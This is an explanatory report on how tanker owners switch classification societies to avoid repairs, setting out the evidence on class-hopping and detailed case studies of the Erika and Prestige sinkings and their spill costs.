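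The owner's calculation leaves out the danger to the crew and the coast. An owner whose company has only one ship can lose little more than that ship and its insurance. Vuillemey's *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* argues that shipping firms have put their vessels into one-ship subsidiaries and used flags of convenience largely to escape regulation and liability. The paper's statistical tests concern ownership and flags, but an owner who has limited its liability in this way also has less to fear from a lenient survey.

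### A market that paid old and new tankers alike

An owner might still pay for the repairs if charterers paid more for a sound ship. In March 2000, three months after the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany, the European Commission concluded that charterers did not pay more. Its report, *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade*, found no significant difference between freight rates for young and old tankers. The oldest and cheapest ships apparently often set the price for everyone, so it was "difficult to make quality pay", and small, low-cost operators were taking business from established companies.

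The Commission blamed a change in how oil companies hired ships. In 1974 the companies owned 40 per cent of the tanker fleet and had another 50 per cent on long-term charter, which left 10 per cent for short-term hire on the spot market. By 1999 they owned 25 per cent, and the spot market had grown to 50 per cent. A company that hires a tanker for one voyage gains much less from the ship's long-term maintenance than a company that owns it.

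Yet the Commission counted 77 tankers lost between January 1992 and March 1999, of which 60 were over 20 years old. Tankers of that age made up about 41 per cent of the fleet at the start of 1999. On these figures, an old tanker was roughly five times as likely to be lost as a younger one, although the comparison is crude because the fleet's age changed over the period.

The Commission was arguing for new laws, and it based its claim about freight rates on "market observations" that it did not set out. It also acknowledged that most major oil companies would charter only ships that their own inspectors had checked. These companies used a ship's condition much as insurers use class, to decide which ships to accept. Once a tanker had passed, its owner was unlikely to earn more by replacing more steel.

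### What a society loses by being strict

If the tanker leaves, the society in Tokyo loses the survey fees and probably the statutory work as well. It may also lose other ships. Suppose the manager in Athens has twenty ships with the society, each worth $50,000 a year in fees (again an invented figure). A dispute over one tanker's steel then puts $1 million a year at risk. The society loses that money at once if it is strict, but if the ship is scrapped soon enough, nobody may ever discover that a survey was lenient.

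This gives a society a reason to be more lenient with some customers than with others, and there were reports in 2000 that societies did so. The European Commission described strong competition for clients, a growing number of societies of uneven quality and a growing tendency to switch class. It noted doubts in the industry about whether every IACS member met the required standard. Standards reportedly also varied within single societies, depending on the flag state or the client. These were reports rather than measurements, but if they were accurate, a list of approved societies could not protect an insurer from class-hopping, because an owner could get a more lenient survey from another society on the list or, if it was a large customer, perhaps from its current one.

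Competition affects new ships as well. Hans Payer of the German society Germanischer Lloyd wrote that overcapacity in shipbuilding had put pressure on owners, shipyards and societies to make ships cheaper to build, which could threaten safety. In *Tanker, Bulker Safety Among GL Priorities*, he welcomed proposals for uniform international standards for new ships. A common minimum helps a strict society because a rival can no longer win the contract by accepting thinner steel. It helps much less with repairs, which depend heavily on how carefully a surveyor inspects the ship and how long the owner gets to do the work.

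Classification societies also need a good reputation, which discourages leniency, and port states have made their records easier to see. In *Flag and Class*, Laursen (2012) describes a new Paris MoU list that "names and shames" classification societies as well as flags. Lloyd's Register now uses its port state control rankings to attract owners who are considering a transfer.

This restraint is limited because a society's reputation depends on thousands of ships, and a surveyor who accepts thin plates on one tanker will hardly change a large society's detention rate. Port inspectors also see little of the hull structure while a ship is loading or unloading, so a society could keep a good record while missing the defects that sink tankers.

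### Evidence from 7,500 ships

One owner leaving within an hour does not show that class-hopping is common. The main statistical evidence is Cariou and Wolff's *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (2011). They used six years of port state control records from between 2002 and 2008, covering about 7,500 vessels, to find out which ships were more likely to change flag or society.

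They estimated bivariate probit models. A probit model estimates how a ship's characteristics affect the probability of a yes-or-no event. It gives each ship a score, a weighted sum of those characteristics plus a random term, and predicts the event when the score passes a threshold. A bivariate model does this for two events at once, here a change of flag and a change of class. It allows the two random terms to be correlated, since something outside the data, such as a new owner's preferences, may lead to both changes.

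Cariou and Wolff found that vessels were more likely to change flag and class if they were in relatively bad condition or had changed them before. One would expect both results if some owners move ships to escape demands for repairs. The second result could mean that owners who succeed with one switch try another, or simply that some ships belong to owners who switch often. Lloyd's Register looks at the number of previous transfers before accepting a ship.

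Neither result shows why an owner switched. Ships in poor condition may be sold more often, and the buyer may move the ship to a society it already uses. Cefor found that ships that had changed owner had more frequent insurance claims than ships of similar age that had not, even when the sale was more than ten years in the past. Claims were also high in the years before a sale. Cefor suggests, as one explanation, that some owners replace ships instead of maintaining them, so poorly maintained ships are overrepresented among those sold. Poor condition could therefore be linked to changes of class even if no owner ever changed society to avoid a repair. The previous society may also have withdrawn class, leaving the owner to find another society or stop trading.

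Port states consider a ship's flag and classification society when they choose which ships to inspect. Cariou and Wolff point out that an owner may therefore switch to avoid future inspections. Switching then lowers the owner's expected cost of detention instead of raising it, and can pay even if it saves nothing on repairs.

The two motives can lead owners to different societies. An owner who wants to avoid repairs looks for a lenient surveyor, while one who wants to avoid inspections looks for a society with a good record, which may well be strict. An unscrupulous owner would ideally find a respected society that is lenient with new customers. Data on which societies ships joined would help to separate the motives, but the best test would compare the conditions of class outstanding on the day of transfer with the repairs that the gaining society then required. If expensive conditions regularly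 disappeared after a transfer, it would be hard to attribute the moves to sales or fleet consolidation.

Later research has mostly dealt with flags and inspections. Fan, Luo and Yin (2014), in *Flag choice and Port State Control inspections*, warn that owners choose flags partly in response to inspections, while inspectors choose ships partly by flag, so studying only one of these effects can bias the results. Studies of class are likely to have the same problem. *On ship Detentions* (2023) found that IACS membership was a significant factor in detentions in the Paris MoU region between 2010 and 2021. This suggests that the choice of society still matters to how port states treat ships, but it doesn't show how many owners switch for that reason.

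Port states could also treat a change of class as a warning sign. In *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, Knapp (2007) analysed 183,000 inspections and 11,000 casualties, and recommended using changes of class, withdrawals of class and changes of ownership to help choose ships for inspection. A change of class can be useful for this even if it only accompanies danger rather than causing it. Ships that had recently switched would be inspected sooner, including those whose owners had innocent reasons for switching.

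### How competition can raise standards

Giving one society a monopoly could end class-hopping, but owners would then be unable to leave a society that was slow, expensive or unfair. Under a monopoly, the shipowners who started the Red Book could only have complained. Competition also gives societies a reason to improve their technical advice and send surveyors promptly, which they can do without overlooking corrosion.

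Competition between societies can even reward strictness. A careful owner loses little by choosing a demanding society, because the ship needs few extra repairs, and may gain from fewer inspections and delays. Strict societies could then attract the better ships and leave the worse ones to their rivals. This works only if insurers, charterers and port states can tell the societies apart and treat their ships differently. Insurers that charge the same premium for every society on an approved list give owners little reason to choose a strict one.

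In March 2001 three of the ten IACS members, Lloyd's Register, ABS and Det Norske Veritas, tried to compete by announcing stricter measures of their own, including a plan to stop owners changing society to avoid repairs. MarineLink reports that Moorhouse compared getting results through IACS committees to "pushing treacle up a hill" and conceded that "we may even lose some business". The three said they wanted the others to follow. If all ten had had to act together, the slowest member could have held up the rest. But the three acted fifteen months after the *Erika* sank, under heavy public pressure, and they were large enough to withstand losing some customers. A small society dependent on a few owners of old tankers would have found it much harder to go first.

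## The Erika: how an unsound tanker passed its inspections

When the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999, it had valid class, valid statutory certificates and cover from a mutual insurance club. About eighteen months earlier, its owner had changed classification society just before a special survey, when a change costs an owner least. The timing is consistent with class-hopping, though the new society had at first refused the ship.

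The fullest account is the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, France's permanent commission of enquiry into accidents at sea. CPEM wanted to prevent similar accidents, not to assign blame. It had difficulty getting information and could not establish for certain who ultimately owned the ship. The owner was a Maltese company, Tevere Shipping, controlled by two Liberian companies whose shareholders CPEM could not identify. An Italian firm, Panship, managed the ship.

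### Eight names and four societies

A Japanese yard built the ship in 1975 as one of a series of eight. It traded under eight names and the open-registry flags of Panama, Liberia and Malta. Four members of IACS classed it in turn: the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai until 1980, ABS until 1993, Bureau Veritas until June 1998, and then the Italian society RINA.

Most ships in the series had structural problems at some point. The *Green King* buckled across the deck in 1990, and the *Fenerbahce* needed 185 tonnes of new steel in 1995. IACS members classed all eight ships, but CPEM found that the societies did not exchange information about them. RINA's chief executive complained after the sinking that "no information on this history of problems was available", according to Marine Link's *RINA Says Hull Crack Caused Erika's Doom* (2000).

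The *Erika* was also weakened by the conversion of some cargo tanks into ballast tanks, which hold the seawater that keeps an empty tanker stable. Its owners began converting tanks in 1990, and from 1993 the two No. 2 tanks, on either side of the hull just forward of the middle, carried only seawater. Heavy oil tends to protect a cargo tank's steel, but a ballast tank alternates between seawater and salty air, which corrode it. The *Erika* usually carried heavy fuel oil heated to about 65°C, which made the corrosion worse by causing condensation in the neighboring ballast tanks.

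Heavy fuel oil was a common cargo for old tankers because it doesn't need clean tanks. CPEM concluded that freight rates for it covered an owner's costs only if the owner cut spending drastically, above all on maintenance. This agrees with the European Commission's view that the market did not pay for quality.

### What two societies found in the tanks

Bureau Veritas knew about the corrosion. Its special survey in 1993 had found important parts of the structure at least 10 per cent thinner than when new. At Ravenna in April 1997, its surveyor judged the No. 2 tanks unacceptable because the steel had lost up to 19 per cent of its thickness. Several transverse webs, the deep steel frames that stiffen the hull from side to side, had deteriorated so badly near the top that the owner had to replace those parts. The tanks had no protective coating.

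In February 1998 the owner asked RINA to look at the ship with a view to changing class. RINA's surveyor spent two days aboard at Aliaga in Turkey while the ship was handling cargo, and so could not inspect the cargo tanks or the starboard No. 2 tank, which later failed. The surveyor found that the deck plating had lost between 18 and 68 per cent of its thickness and had holes in one area. The port No. 2 tank had cracked web frames, and its ladders were so corroded that the tank was hard to inspect.

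The surveyor reported that RINA should not accept the ship without major repairs, and Panship dropped its plan to move the ship in March. The report is unlikely to have encouraged an owner looking for a lenient society. At this stage, RINA's incentive to win a customer did not stop its surveyor from writing a highly critical report.

### The move to RINA

The ship's class certificate from Bureau Veritas ran until 4 June 1998. In May the owner asked for an extension to let the ship reach a repair yard. Bureau Veritas surveyed the ship at Naples on 2 and 3 June and issued a provisional certificate, valid for a few days, for a voyage without cargo to Bijela in Montenegro. RINA took over as the ship's classification society on 23 or 24 June, just as the special survey was starting.

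IACS already had a transfer agreement that required the gaining society to take on all the losing society's outstanding requirements and report back, according to the French text of the inquiry report published by Vie publique. The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions* reports that both societies said they had followed the rules. The yard's list of work drew on Bureau Veritas's recommendations as well as RINA's February survey, so the known repairs were carried over in the transfer, at least formally.

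The timing is still suspicious, but CPEM does not say what Bureau Veritas would have demanded at a special survey of its own, so it is unclear whether the owner gained by leaving. The failure to share enough information is clearer. Under the agreement, the new society received a list of requirements, and CPEM recommended that societies hand over the complete file in future.

### Seven thousand measurements

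The special survey lasted from 23 June to 15 August 1998. A company approved by RINA measured the steel at about 7,000 points. The main lengthwise parts of the hull had lost about 10 per cent of their thickness on average, and the deck 14 to 16 per cent. In the No. 2 tanks, the upper parts of the transverse structure had lost between 9 and 27 per cent.

CPEM considered 7,000 measurements too few for a ship of this size. Only 250 were on the main deck, which CPEM's other figures suggest had an area of roughly 3,200 square metres, so there was about one reading for every 13 square metres. CPEM later concluded that the most dangerous corrosion was in deep, isolated spots of only a few square centimetres, which a survey at that density could easily miss.

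The yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel, including 8 or 9 per cent of the deck, half the lengthwise deck stiffeners in the No. 2 tanks and the tops of most of their webs. The repair was substantial, but the *Fenerbahce* needed 650 tonnes of new steel at its special survey in 2000.

CPEM also criticised the quality of the work. Some of the new deck plates were 14 or 12 millimetres thick, although the originals had been 16. The yard apparently had no 16-millimetre plate, and the argument for accepting 14 was that the difference fell within a 25 per cent tolerance. A 12-millimetre plate uses up all of that tolerance when new. Nobody examined the welds with X-rays or ultrasound, even in sensitive areas.

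Haste probably contributed. An owner and a society should start preparing a special survey almost a year ahead, but here they had only weeks after the transfer. RINA's surveyor was not always present during the repairs, and sent the thickness measurements to head office for technical analysis only in September, after the ship had gone back to work with RINA's highest class. RINA had been strict about accepting the ship, but it was much less careful about checking the repairs on which its acceptance depended.

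### Ten inspections outside the tanks

Port inspectors had found many faults in the *Erika*. CPEM lists eight port inspections from 1996 onwards and two detentions, one at Rotterdam in December 1997, partly for corrosion in the crew's quarters. McCarthy's *Legal commentary on issues arising from Captain Botterill's Address*, a lawyer's presentation on the case, records 16 inspections and five detentions from 1991 to 1999.

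None of these inspectors thoroughly examined the internal structure, because it is very difficult to enter even the ballast tanks while a ship is loading or unloading. The oil companies' inspectors had the same problem. CPEM found them competent and conscientious, and they often stayed aboard for ten hours or more. Between the 1998 repairs and the sinking, the ship had ten inspections by people other than RINA's surveyors:

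| Date | Inspector | What the inspector examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 1998 | Total | Not the tanks; noted poor coatings | Total hired the ship four times in 1999 |
| 25 January 1999 | Shell | Not the ballast tanks | Accepted at Shell terminals, but too old for Shell to hire |
| 3 April and 20 November 1999 | Texaco (twice) | No internal inspection; the second report repeated the captain's account | Approved until August 2000 |
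| 8 May 1999 | Italian port state control and an inspector for Malta | Port inspector checked certificates only; CPEM never obtained the Maltese report | No deficiencies found by the port inspector |
| 12 November 1999 | Russian port state control | Equipment and markings | Four deficiencies |
| 23 November 1999 | Exxon | No structural inspection | Refused at first, then approved from 10 December |
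| 23 November 1999 | BP Amoco | Not the ballast tanks; cited the 1998 measurements | Refused until the owner corrected deficiencies |
| 3 December 1999 | Repsol | No structural inspection | Approved until May 2000 |

Neither the oil companies' inspectors nor the port inspectors examined the ship's structure, so their own chance of finding the dangerous corrosion was close to zero. To judge the tanks, they relied on RINA's survey, the owner's documents and what the captain told them. If each of the ten inspections had instead had an independent one-in-four chance of finding the corrosion, the chance that all ten would miss it would have been 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent.

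In its inspection report, Exxon noted poor coatings in the ballast tanks but added that a RINA surveyor had looked the next day and found "nothing out of the ordinary". Exxon's letter of approval took effect two days before the Erika broke up.

A superficial inspection could even do harm. In May 1998 Norwegian inspectors had found eleven deficiencies, including corrosion of the hull, and asked for the ship to get priority for inspection. The Italian inspection a year later was officially "extended" but covered only certificates, so it found nothing wrong. That result cancelled the priority and lowered the ship's target factor, the score port states used to choose ships for inspection. The score would have been 40 after the Norwegian visit, but CPEM later put it at no more than 12.

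Successive captains went into the ballast tanks and reported the corrosion, and BP's inspector recorded that one captain was particularly alarmed about the starboard No. 2 tank. The last captain had seen that the tanks were heavily corroded but could not judge what that meant for the ship's strength. He too relied on the certificate, pointing out that the ship had recently had a major survey and held the highest class from an IACS member.

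Most oil companies were more cautious when their own cargo was at stake. Apart from Total, the companies in CPEM's account hired the *Erika* for only two of its last forty voyages. Age limits seem to have influenced them more than anything their inspectors saw. CPEM mentions no inspections by the ship's club, Steamship Mutual, or by its hull insurer, though either may have made some.

### Two months to measure the steel

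RINA had another chance to act at the 1999 annual survey, which it carried out in two parts. At Genoa in August, its surveyor checked only the engine and the system that fills cargo tanks with inert gas. RINA surveyed the hull at Augusta, Sicily, from 22 to 24 November. CPEM gives the permitted period as 15 May to 15 November, which would make the hull survey about a week late. Under the present IACS rules, a late annual survey suspends class automatically.

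The surveyor at Augusta found worn deck stiffeners in the No. 2 tanks, a corroded ladder, and more corrosion in the bow tank, but did not measure the stiffeners' thickness. RINA instead imposed conditions of class that required measurements by January 2000, and the ship kept trading. CPEM found these conditions worrying because an annual survey would not normally lead to such demands, especially so soon after a special survey.

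The Motorship reports that RINA restored the ship's full carrying capacity of 37,283 tonnes at the same time. The owner had asked for a temporary limit of 29,990 tonnes because of access restrictions, not doubts about the hull, so lifting it may have been routine. But the last cargo alone weighed more than 30,800 tonnes, which was over the temporary limit.

The owner apparently meant to have the measurements done at the next port, Cartagena. A contractor reportedly came aboard there but postponed the job because equipment was missing, and nobody came at Corunna or Dunkirk. The ship sank before the deadline, so an insurer who asked about conditions of class would have learned of the problem but would not have found a breach.

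Earlier measurements might not have saved the ship either. RINA wanted readings from the deck stiffeners and the bow tank, but CPEM thinks the collapse began in the bulkhead, or wall, between the starboard No. 2 tank and a cargo tank. A team inside the tank might have noticed the bulkhead too, but RINA's conditions did not require it to look there.

RINA was firmer with the ship's manager, Panship. It audited the company in August 1999, found serious failings and recommended that Malta suspend Panship's safety management certificate. Only Malta had the power to do so, and it did not act. CPEM thought a suspension might have changed what followed.

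### The last voyage

The *Erika* left Dunkirk for Italy on 8 December 1999, carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on a voyage for Total. In the Bay of Biscay it met winds of force 8 to 9 and waves of more than six metres. CPEM regarded this as ordinary winter weather for the area, which a ship with the highest class should have withstood.

At 12.40 on 11 December the ship began to lean to starboard. Oil was leaking through the bulkhead into the starboard No. 2 tank, which should have been almost empty. The captain pumped out ballast to straighten the ship and sent a distress call at 14.08. At 14.30 the chief mate reported three cracks in the deck, the longest about 2.4 metres. Soon afterwards the captain cancelled the distress call because he thought he had the situation under control. He later turned towards Donges, on the Loire. The French maritime authorities did not hear of the cracks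 until about 21.15.

The cracks widened overnight. At about six in the morning the side plating of the damaged tank tore away, and just after eight the ship broke in two. Helicopters rescued all 26 crew members.

### Why the hull broke

The hull had passed a standard strength test on paper. Engineers treat a ship as a long beam that bends over the waves, and calculate the stress on it as

bending stress = bending moment ÷ section modulus.

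The bending moment measures how strongly the cargo and waves bend the hull. The section modulus measures the hull's resistance to bending, which falls as the steel gets thinner. Using the 1998 measurements, CPEM calculated a stress of 167 newtons per square millimetre in the middle of the deck, below the permitted 194. The section modulus there was 5.5 per cent above the IACS minimum.

But this calculation assumes that all the parts are still joined. CPEM calculated that a typical deck panel would buckle at 155 newtons per square millimetre with its stiffeners attached, but at only 43 if one came loose. It thought this unlikely for the repaired deck, but said the same reasoning applied to the bulkheads. An acceptable average thickness therefore did not show that the ship was safe.

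In CPEM's reconstruction, a crack in the bulkhead let the oil through and weakened the webs beside it. The webs buckled, the side plating cracked and tore off, and the bottom gave way. CPEM blamed poor maintenance and rapid corrosion, and also called the repairs at Bijela a decisive factor. It found that the loading, course and speed were not decisive.

RINA agreed that the failure was progressive but placed the first crack in the hull below the waterline. It said this crack was "misjudged and mishandled" for 18 hours, according to Marine Link's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. RINA maintained that it had acted correctly, and it had an obvious interest in directing attention to the crew. CPEM criticised the captain for not following the emergency plan and Panship for not alerting the French authorities, but it concluded that nothing could have saved the ship by then.

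Malta's own investigation makes that harder to accept. As McCarthy summarises it, the Maltese report of 2000 blamed a combination of corrosion, cracks, design weaknesses, the sea state, and the quality of the repairs and of RINA's survey. Malta had appointed RINA to act for it, so it had little to gain from criticising the survey. In early 2001, the head of Malta's maritime authority said he saw no major differences so far between the French findings and his own (Business Today, 2001).

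The owner argued that he had no technical experience and relied on Panship, which scheduled the surveys, organised the repairs and recommended the move to RINA. He had never dealt directly with RINA or the yard. CPEM accepted this description, but said that he knew of the surveys at Aliaga and Augusta and "could not therefore be unaware of the real condition of his vessel".

It is much harder to say how many other ships had similar hidden defects. CPEM noted that a few hundred tankers of similar construction were still trading and named four others that had broken up since 1992, but it did not say how many had equally bad tanks and survived. The *Erika* therefore shows how a series of inspections can fail, but it does not show how often this happens.

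### The spill and its cost

The Erika spilled about 19,800 tonnes of oil, which polluted some 400 kilometres of shoreline, according to *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2009), a report from the international compensation funds (IOPC Funds). Salvage crews recovered about 10,000 more tonnes from the wreck in 2000, according to ITOPF's *ERIKA, West of France, 1999*.

By September 2009 victims had submitted 7,131 claims totalling €388.9 million. The club and the compensation fund had paid €129.7 million, of which €76.1 million went to tourism businesses and €31.9 million to clean-up work. The amount paid had not changed when IOPC Funds (2015) reported the case closed.

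The payments understate the damage, partly because Total agreed to claim only after the other victims. Total spent €200 million on the clean-up, according to gCaptain's *More Than a Decade Later, Total Loses Battle Over MV Erika*. The insurer ITIC (2024) puts the overall damage at roughly €500 million, and the French courts later held RINA and other defendants jointly liable for it. Steamship Mutual paid €12.8 million under the liability convention, about 2.6 per cent of that estimate.

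## The Prestige: survey reforms proposed but not in force

The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed it since its launch in 1976, so this was not a case of class-hopping. Before the sinking, ABS had seen computer analyses of two sister ships, called for stricter surveys of old tankers and investigated a structural failure on another tanker in its class. The case therefore concerns how a classification society responds to warnings it already has.

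Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Spain brought against ABS in New York and lost. In the 2012 appeal judgment, Judge Livingston set out many undisputed facts but decided only that Spain lacked enough evidence of recklessness. She did not assess how well ABS did its job.

### What ABS proposed after the *Erika*

In February 2000, two months after the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed that the leading societies jointly adopt stricter rules for older ships. Its press release said they needed to do so "immediately". RINA supported the proposals, and Bureau Veritas had similar ideas, according to Marine Link's *Bureau Veritas To Suggest Safety Rules To French Government*. But the societies rejected or postponed some of the proposals, weakened others and set later starting dates for the rest. ABS did not put any of them into force on its own.

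Three of these proposals might have affected the *Prestige*, as might a fourth change that ABS recommended in October 2001.

| Change | What became of it | Effect on the *Prestige* |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect all ballast tanks every year on ships over 15 | From July 2001, compulsory only for ballast tanks next to heated cargo tanks | Even the full version would not have covered the tank that failed, which counted as a cargo tank |
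| Send two surveyors to intermediate and special surveys of older ships | In force for tankers of this size from 1 July 2001 | The ship's last special survey had ended six weeks earlier |
| Add an analysis of structural fatigue to special surveys from about age 15 | Never adopted | Would have applied to the special survey in 2001 |
| Inspect tanks used for both cargo and ballast every year on certain older tankers | Not in force by May 2002 | Would have covered the tank that failed |

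### Warnings inside ABS

ABS could use its own records without the other societies' agreement. In March 2000 it said in its trade magazine that it was reviewing the survey records of the 900 ships in its class over 20 years old, so that it would not overlook serious problems. It never carried out that review in any meaningful way.

An ABS subsidiary, Marine Services, also sold owners a computer analysis called SafeHull, which predicts where a ship's structure will corrode or suffer fatigue (cracking under repeated loads). The subsidiary analysed the *Alexandros* in 1996 and the *Centaur* in 1998. Both tankers were built in the same period as the *Prestige* and to essentially the same plans. Spain said the results showed that parts of the structure were especially prone to fatigue and corrosion. The owners of the *Prestige* had never bought an analysis, and senior ABS staff reviewed the results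 for the other two ships but did not pass them to the surveyors of the *Prestige*.

Gus Bourneuf, then ABS's chief surveyor, testified that the society treated each analysis as specific to one ship, because fatigue depends on where a ship sails, what it carries and much else. This is a good reason not to assume that the *Prestige* had the same weaknesses, but a much weaker reason not to tell a surveyor where to look first. With the *Erika*'s sister ships, information had failed to pass between societies, while here it failed to reach the surveyors within a single society.

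Other warnings concerned the *Prestige* itself. In 1997 ABS put it on an internal watch list of ships that port states had detained more than once, and urged surveyors to take extra care. In 1998 a surveyor recommended downgrading the recorded condition of some ballast tanks so that ABS would inspect them every year, but ABS did not follow the advice. In 2000 a surveyor in Dubai disagreed with the ship's operators about its condition, and Spain complained that his supervisors had not supported him. This looks like deference to a customer, though the judgment does not record what the dispute was about or why the supervisors acted as they did.

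### The special survey at Guangzhou

The last special survey took place in Guangzhou, China, from 2 April to 19 May 2001. The fullest account is the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004). The Authority was the ship's flag state regulator and had delegated most of the statutory surveys to ABS, so it had some interest in defending them.

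Most of the new steel went into the two No. 3 wing tanks, one on each side of the hull amidships. The yard replaced the upper parts of their webs, many of which had already been replaced in 1996, and the upper two thirds of the bulkhead between the starboard No. 3 tank and the empty ballast tank in front of it. Steel that needs replacing twice in five years suggests rapid corrosion, but nobody can calculate the rate because ABS kept no record of how thin the old steel was, and no society's rules required one. The No. 3 tanks had no protective coating. The managers were evidently worried, since they chose to fit anodes, pieces of metal that corrode in place of the hull.

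Only one surveyor attended at a time. On 23 May ABS's Hong Kong office faxed a summary of the findings to headquarters in Houston, which renewed the class certificate the next day without waiting for the full report on the thickness measurements. In February 2000 Bourneuf had asked to personally receive survey reports on tankers over 20 years old, but the judgment leaves open whether that order still applied.

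After the sinking, ABS asked IACS to audit its surveys. The auditors found the surveys thorough and diligent but had some reservations about ABS's procedures. ABS belonged to IACS, which weakens the finding, but observers from the European Commission, the UN's International Maritime Organization and the tanker owners' association Intertanko did not dissent. Spain maintained that the Guangzhou survey was inadequate, but the case against that survey is much weaker than the case against the *Erika*'s repairs.

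### The *Castor* and the last annual survey

In late December 2000 another old tanker in ABS class, the *Castor*, suffered a major structural failure while carrying gasoline. ABS investigated, and in October 2001 it reported that its rules should not have been less strict for tanks used for both cargo and ballast than for tanks used only for ballast. It recommended inspecting both kinds every year on certain older tankers.

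The *Prestige*'s No. 3 tanks, for example, had served as ballast tanks until March 2001 and carried oil only once after that, yet the survey records listed them as cargo tanks. Their steel had little of the protection that oil gives a cargo tank, but the rules still exempted them from annual inspection.

Seven months after the *Castor* report, an ABS surveyor carried out the *Prestige*'s annual survey at Dubai, from 15 to 25 May 2002, without entering any cargo or ballast tank. The *Castor* recommendation was not yet in force. But the surveyor also missed an already compulsory inspection of the No. 2 aft ballast tanks, which were next to heated cargo tanks. He asked the master about heating and, perhaps because of a language problem, understood that the ship had none. ABS's survey summary did not mention heating, and the surveyor did not consult the survey file on board.

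The day after the hull failed, ABS said that the ship had fully complied with its requirements, according to Marine Link's *ABS Confirms Prestige Casualty* (2002). That statement overlooked the missed inspection, though the Bahamas Maritime Authority thinks that inspecting the No. 2 tanks would probably have revealed nothing significant. The master and chief officer went into both pairs of tanks twice that autumn and reported no defects, but they could not get close to most of the structure.

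Port inspectors had few recent chances to find problems with the ship. The last general inspection in a European port that the Authority lists was at Rotterdam in September 1999. The Authority also says that no port state ever detained the ship, which is hard to reconcile with ABS's watch list.

### The disputed fax

Spain alleged that Efstratios Kostazos, then the ship's master, faxed ABS in August 2002 to report serious structural and mechanical problems and ask for an emergency inspection. ABS disputed that it had received and ignored such a warning.

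The fax was addressed to Marine Services, the subsidiary that sold SafeHull, and Livingston found no evidence that it reached ABS itself. The judgment does not establish whether Marine Services received it. The fax is therefore weak evidence of what ABS knew. But if Marine Services did receive it, an urgent warning from a ship's captain went no further than an office that did not carry out class surveys.

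### Why the hull failed

On 13 November 2002 the *Prestige* was carrying 76,972 tonnes of heavy fuel oil from the Baltic when a large wave struck it off Cape Finisterre at 15.10. The crew heard a loud bang, and within about ten minutes the ship was leaning roughly 20 degrees to starboard. The Bahamas Maritime Authority concluded that the side of the starboard No. 3 tank had probably given way first, and that water then broke through into the No. 2 aft tank.

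Investigators disagreed about the cause. French investigators tentatively blamed the bulkhead between these two tanks, although the Guangzhou yard had renewed most of it. Spain blamed the bulkhead between the No. 3 tank and the centre cargo tank. ABS initially considered a breaking wave, a collision with cargo lost from other ships, and a failure near the repaired bulkhead, according to The Motorship's *Timeline to disaster*.

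The Authority thought a collision unlikely but could not rule out five other causes, alone or together: contact with vessels alongside, fatigue, failure of the bulkhead, stresses from joining new steel to old, and corrosion. The ship had spent 131 days that summer and autumn storing oil at St Petersburg, where barges berthed on its starboard side 56 times. The Authority doubted that corrosion alone could explain the failure so soon after the repairs.

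The Spanish Supreme Court was harsher. According to IOPC Funds (2016), the court blamed the owner for poor maintenance and for a structural fault the owner knew about. It also found that the ship was overloaded by more than 2,000 tonnes, though the Authority had calculated that it was 465 tonnes under its winter limit.

Most of these explanations involve the tank that a surveyor would have entered in May 2002 if the *Castor* recommendation had been in force. But that survey would have been too early to find damage from St Petersburg, and ordinary surveys do not reveal stresses left by welding. The proposed reforms would have improved the chance of finding a weakness, but they might well not have saved the ship.

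### Spain refuses a place of refuge

The damaged ship stayed afloat for six days. Helicopters evacuated 24 of the 27 crew. The master flooded two empty port tanks to bring the ship upright, which raised the bending moment on the hull to 121 per cent of the normal limit. The ship drifted to within about five miles of the coast before tugs brought it under control on 14 November.

The master asked for a place of refuge, meaning sheltered water where the crew could stabilise the ship and unload the oil. The Spanish authorities refused and had the ship towed north-west, towards worse weather. Before flying the salvage team out to the ship, they made the team promise to take it 120 miles offshore. When the team landed at about 03.30 on 15 November, plating was breaking off the ship's side. They asked again for shelter, and Spain refused again. Portugal later barred the ship from its waters. On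 19 November it broke in two and sank.

Spain feared that the ship would run aground and cause a concentrated spill. An expert had advised that transferring the oil to another ship was impractical, and officials believed that the oil would solidify if the ship sank in deep water. They thought it would stop flowing at +3°C, but the true figure was closer to −3°C. Entering port was also difficult because La Coruña barred ships of that draught and its chief pilot would attempt the entry only if absolved of responsibility.

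The Bahamas Maritime Authority says it is "certain" that the ship could have survived the journey to a refuge. The ship stayed afloat for six days in rough seas, which makes this very plausible but does not show that unloading would have succeeded. The Spanish Supreme Court found the official's decision debatable but logical and prudent. The court was deciding whether the official had committed a crime, not whether shelter would have reduced the damage. Shelter probably would have reduced it, because the tow exposed the hull to more waves and spread the leaking oil along a coast full of inlets.

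Other coastal states had made similar choices. Marine Link's *ABS* (2001) reports that none near the damaged *Castor* would offer it shelter in January 2001. Valid certificates do little to help a damaged ship find shelter, because they describe its condition before the damage.

### The cost of the spill

The *Prestige* spilled about 63,272 tonnes of oil, according to IOPC Funds, more than three times as much as the *Erika*. Claimants in Spain, France and Portugal sought about €1.15 billion from the funds, which assessed the claims at roughly €367 million. The owner's liability limit and the compensation fund together provided only €171.5 million, and by March 2016 victims and governments had received about €121 million.

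Other estimates were far higher. Spain's public prosecutor put the damage in Spain alone at €4.3 billion, based on a theoretical study. Claims in the Spanish criminal case came to €2.3 billion, about half for harm to the environment itself.

### Whether ABS feared losing customers

A society that tightens its rules alone may lose customers to its rivals. Suppose two societies each class 100 old tankers for $50,000 a year per ship, and each is considering an expensive extra inspection. If only one requires the inspection, 30 of its tankers move to the other. Preventing disasters also improves the whole profession's reputation, so each society gains $500,000 a year for every society that requires the inspection.

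| Invented figures, $ million a year | B tightens | B does not tighten |
|---|---|---|
| **A tightens** | A earns 6.0, B earns 6.0 | A earns 4.0, B earns 7.0 |
| **A does not tighten** | A earns 7.0, B earns 4.0 | A earns 5.0, B earns 5.0 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 million more by not tightening, and the same is true of B. Yet both would earn more if both tightened than if neither did. Economists call this a collective action problem. A joint rule or a limit on transfers can solve it. In this example, tightening alone would pay if fewer than ten tankers left.

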